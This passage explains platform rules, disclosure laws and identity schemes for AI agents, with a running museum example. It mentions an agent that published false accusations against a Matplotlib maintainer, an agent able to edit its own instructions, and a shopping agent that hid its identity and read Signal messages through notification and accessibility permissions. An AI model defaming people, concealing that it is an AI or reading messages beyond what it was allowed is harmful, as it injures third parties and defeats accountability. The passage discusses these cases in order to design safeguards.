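The appeals court pointed out that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Amazon did so in September by blocking Muse from its store. Customers who sent the agent to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had accepted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both the block and the amended complaint rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

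Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon may also have commercial reasons to object, since it sells its own AI agents, and Muse can bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages.

For most owners, a platform's terms matter sooner than a lawsuit, because the platform can close an account the same day. These are the main rules of four large services as of 2025. Platforms change their rules often, so an owner should read the current version before connecting an agent.

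| Platform | Automated posting | Label or named owner | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Allows it through its programming interface, but requires written approval for AI bots that reply to people | The account must state what it is and who is responsible | 2,400 posts a day |
| Discord | Allows separate bot accounts and bans automation of ordinary accounts | Discord adds a label, and larger bots need verification | 50 requests a second |
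| Telegram | Allows separate bot accounts | The username normally ends in "bot", with no public owner's name | About one message a second in a chat |
| LinkedIn | Bans unauthorised bots that post, comment or send messages | Has no general label that would make them acceptable | None, because it bans them |

These limits wouldn't protect readers from a mistaken agent. X's limit of 2,400 posts a day averages 100 an hour, five times as many as the museum's agent sent on the night it went wrong. The limits mainly protect a service from spam and overload, so the museum needs its own, much lower limit.

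How an agent connects to a platform can matter as much as what it posts. Discord allows a reply from a bot account but forbids the same reply from an ordinary account that software controls. An owner who gives a browser agent her password may therefore break a rule that she would have followed by using the platform's API.

### Communities that require a person

Some communities require more than a label. Matplotlib, the charting library whose maintainer an agent attacked, lets contributors use AI as an aid, but they must understand the change, be able to explain why it is right and add something from their own knowledge. They can't just pass a request to a model and submit the result, even if the code works.

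Requiring a person to understand the code is stricter than requiring approval, because people can approve code they don't understand. The requirement protects volunteer reviewers' time, since an agent can write a change in minutes that a maintainer may need an hour to check. A human contributor can also answer questions about the change and may later help maintain it.

The rule is hard to enforce because a contributor who is asked to explain the code can pass the question to the agent and paste its answer. It still gives maintainers a clear reason to close a submission without proving that the code is bad. The museum could adopt a similar rule for letters to donors, requiring whoever signs a letter to know enough about it to discuss it with the donor by phone.

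### Limits on the device

A platform's terms don't help when an agent reads messages straight from a phone or laptop. Testers working with Reuters got Muse to read messages in Signal without using Meta's official tool for connecting apps. On an Android phone, Muse used its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple provides for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

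In November 2026, Apple released an update that sharply restricted developers' use of those tools on Macs and added permissions designed for agents. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that the update blocked the method the testers had used. Signal announced its own restrictions the same week, on 20 November, and turned them on by default.

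On iPhones, Signal now blocks screenshots inside the app so that Siri AI can't read the screen. On Android, it turns on its screen protection when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) describes a test in which a screenshot showed only Signal's logo. An agent could still find message content in files on the device, and Signal can't reliably block screenshots on Macs. Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to let any app block agents from accessing its screen, files and notifications.

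Such limits protect people who never agreed to let an agent read their messages. When a donor writes to the museum's director on Signal, the director's permission settings determine whether software can read the message. The director can turn Signal's protection off, and the donor may not know. The restrictions also affect legitimate uses. Someone who wants to screenshot a threat as evidence must first disable the block, and tighter rules for accessibility tools could hinder software that disabled people rely on.

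### When an agent has to identify itself

The EU and California both have disclosure laws, but they cover different things. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people. They must design those systems so that people learn, no later than the first contact, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

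Article 50 also requires organisations that use AI to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, but an officer who spends eight seconds on a post would have a weak claim to the exception. Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small businesses.

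Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. A 2026 amendment gave providers more time to comply for systems already on the market. Readers may never see the mark, and rewriting a text easily removes it.

California's bot law has been in force since July 2019 and is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about a message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an automated account on which all or nearly all posts are not the result of a person. An account whose owner reads and approves every post may therefore fall outside the law, although it doesn't specify how much involvement is enough.

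| What the museum does | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent answer a question about wheelchair access | The visitor must learn that it is an AI, unless that is obvious | Probably no duty, because nobody is deceiving a buyer or voter |
| Lets the agent publish an unread post on the town's budget | The museum must disclose that AI wrote it | No duty unless it deceives people to influence a vote |
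| Publishes the same post after the officer reviews it and the museum takes responsibility | No duty to label the text | Probably no duty |
| Has the agent pose as a happy visitor to sell memberships | Anyone it talks to must learn that it is an AI | A violation if the museum means to deceive buyers about the offer |

The review exception in the second and third rows applies to published text. It doesn't remove the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, so the museum should keep the notice in its chat replies even though the officer checks a few of them.

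Neither law would clearly have covered the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The agent wasn't selling anything or seeking votes, and the EU's duties on users of AI exclude personal, non-professional activity, which may include a hobbyist's "social experiment". Even with an AI label, the accusations would still have been false. Disclosure laws help readers judge a source, but the dealer in the museum's example would still need a correction and somebody who can pay for the damage.

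### Tying an agent to somebody accountable

An "AI agent" label doesn't identify anyone the dealer can contact. Several proposals would link an agent to a person or organisation, but they differ in what they would prove.

With a signed agent identity, the agent's software signs each request with a private key, and the platform checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. If a trusted company has linked the key to the museum, the dealer can learn that the museum's agent wrote the post, although anyone who stole the key could still sign as the museum.

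Moltbook's exposed keys would have done less damage if agents had signed their posts, because the platform would have needed to store only public keys, which can't be used to sign a post.

Persuading agents' makers to sign is difficult. In the Amazon case, Perplexity chose not to send a short piece of text that would have identified its agent and that Amazon could have used to block it. A signature is much harder to fake than such a text, but an agent can omit it just as easily and try to pass for a person. Makers will have little reason to identify their agents if doing so mainly gets the agents blocked. Platforms could give signed agents benefits in return, such as higher posting limits.

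Proof of personhood shows that a human holds an account, without necessarily revealing their name. An organisation checks each person once and issues a digital credential, and suitable cryptography can keep websites from linking that person's accounts to one another. This makes fake crowds harder to create, because someone who wants 1,000 accounts on one site would need the credentials of 1,000 people instead of 1,000 email addresses. But the credential doesn't show who wrote a post, and if it hides the holder's name, someone harmed by the post can't use it to find out whom to sue.

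Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy in a particular setting. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will not exceed that level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other agents and developers could then read the certificate.

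A platform could learn from a certificate that nobody approves an agent's posts, but not whether the posts are true or whether an owner who approves posts reads them first. The certificate would lapse whenever the developer changed the model, prompts, tools or setting, though renewal could be quicker after small changes. An agent that can edit its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could, might need a new certificate every week.

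After the attack on Shambaugh, people also discussed "authorized agency", which in its simplest sense means that an agent takes only the kinds of action that an identifiable person has permitted. A signature made with the museum's key might prove that its agent accused the dealer. A record of the permission would also show that the officer had authorised the agent only to answer questions about tickets.

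Such a record would help the museum in a dispute with its software supplier. It shouldn't automatically relieve the museum of responsibility to the dealer, who suffers the same harm whether or not the agent exceeded its permission. The permissions also have to be specific. Matt Robb's "Allow Always" was a record of consent, but he and Meta still disagreed about what it covered.

### Traceability and anonymous speech

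People who need anonymity may also rely on agents. An employee might have an agent rewrite her account of a safety problem so her manager can't recognise her style. A dissident might use one to publish while in hiding. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a rule that forced all agents' owners to publish their legal names would put similar speech at risk.

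South Korea's experience is a reason not to collect every user's identity. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one Korean internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year, finding that it restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts.

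As a compromise, a platform could keep the owner's name off the public page but require a way to reach her. It would hold a verified contact, pass on complaints and reveal the name only under a court order. Many US courts already require a person who wants to unmask an anonymous speaker to identify the exact statements at issue and produce some evidence for the claim. With this arrangement, Shambaugh could have complained to MJ Rathbun's owner on the first day without learning who it was. The store of names would still attract hackers and governments, so the platform should hold as few as possible.

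The hardest part is deciding who has to register. If the duty applies only to agents, a dishonest owner can pretend that her agent is a person. Platforms could prevent this by checking everyone, but that would burden the anonymous human speakers whom the compromise was meant to protect. A better rule would require a reachable owner only for accounts that use a platform's programming interface or post at high volume, and accept that it will miss some agents. The museum has no reason to hide, so it can put its name and a complaints address on its agent's account without waiting for such a rule.
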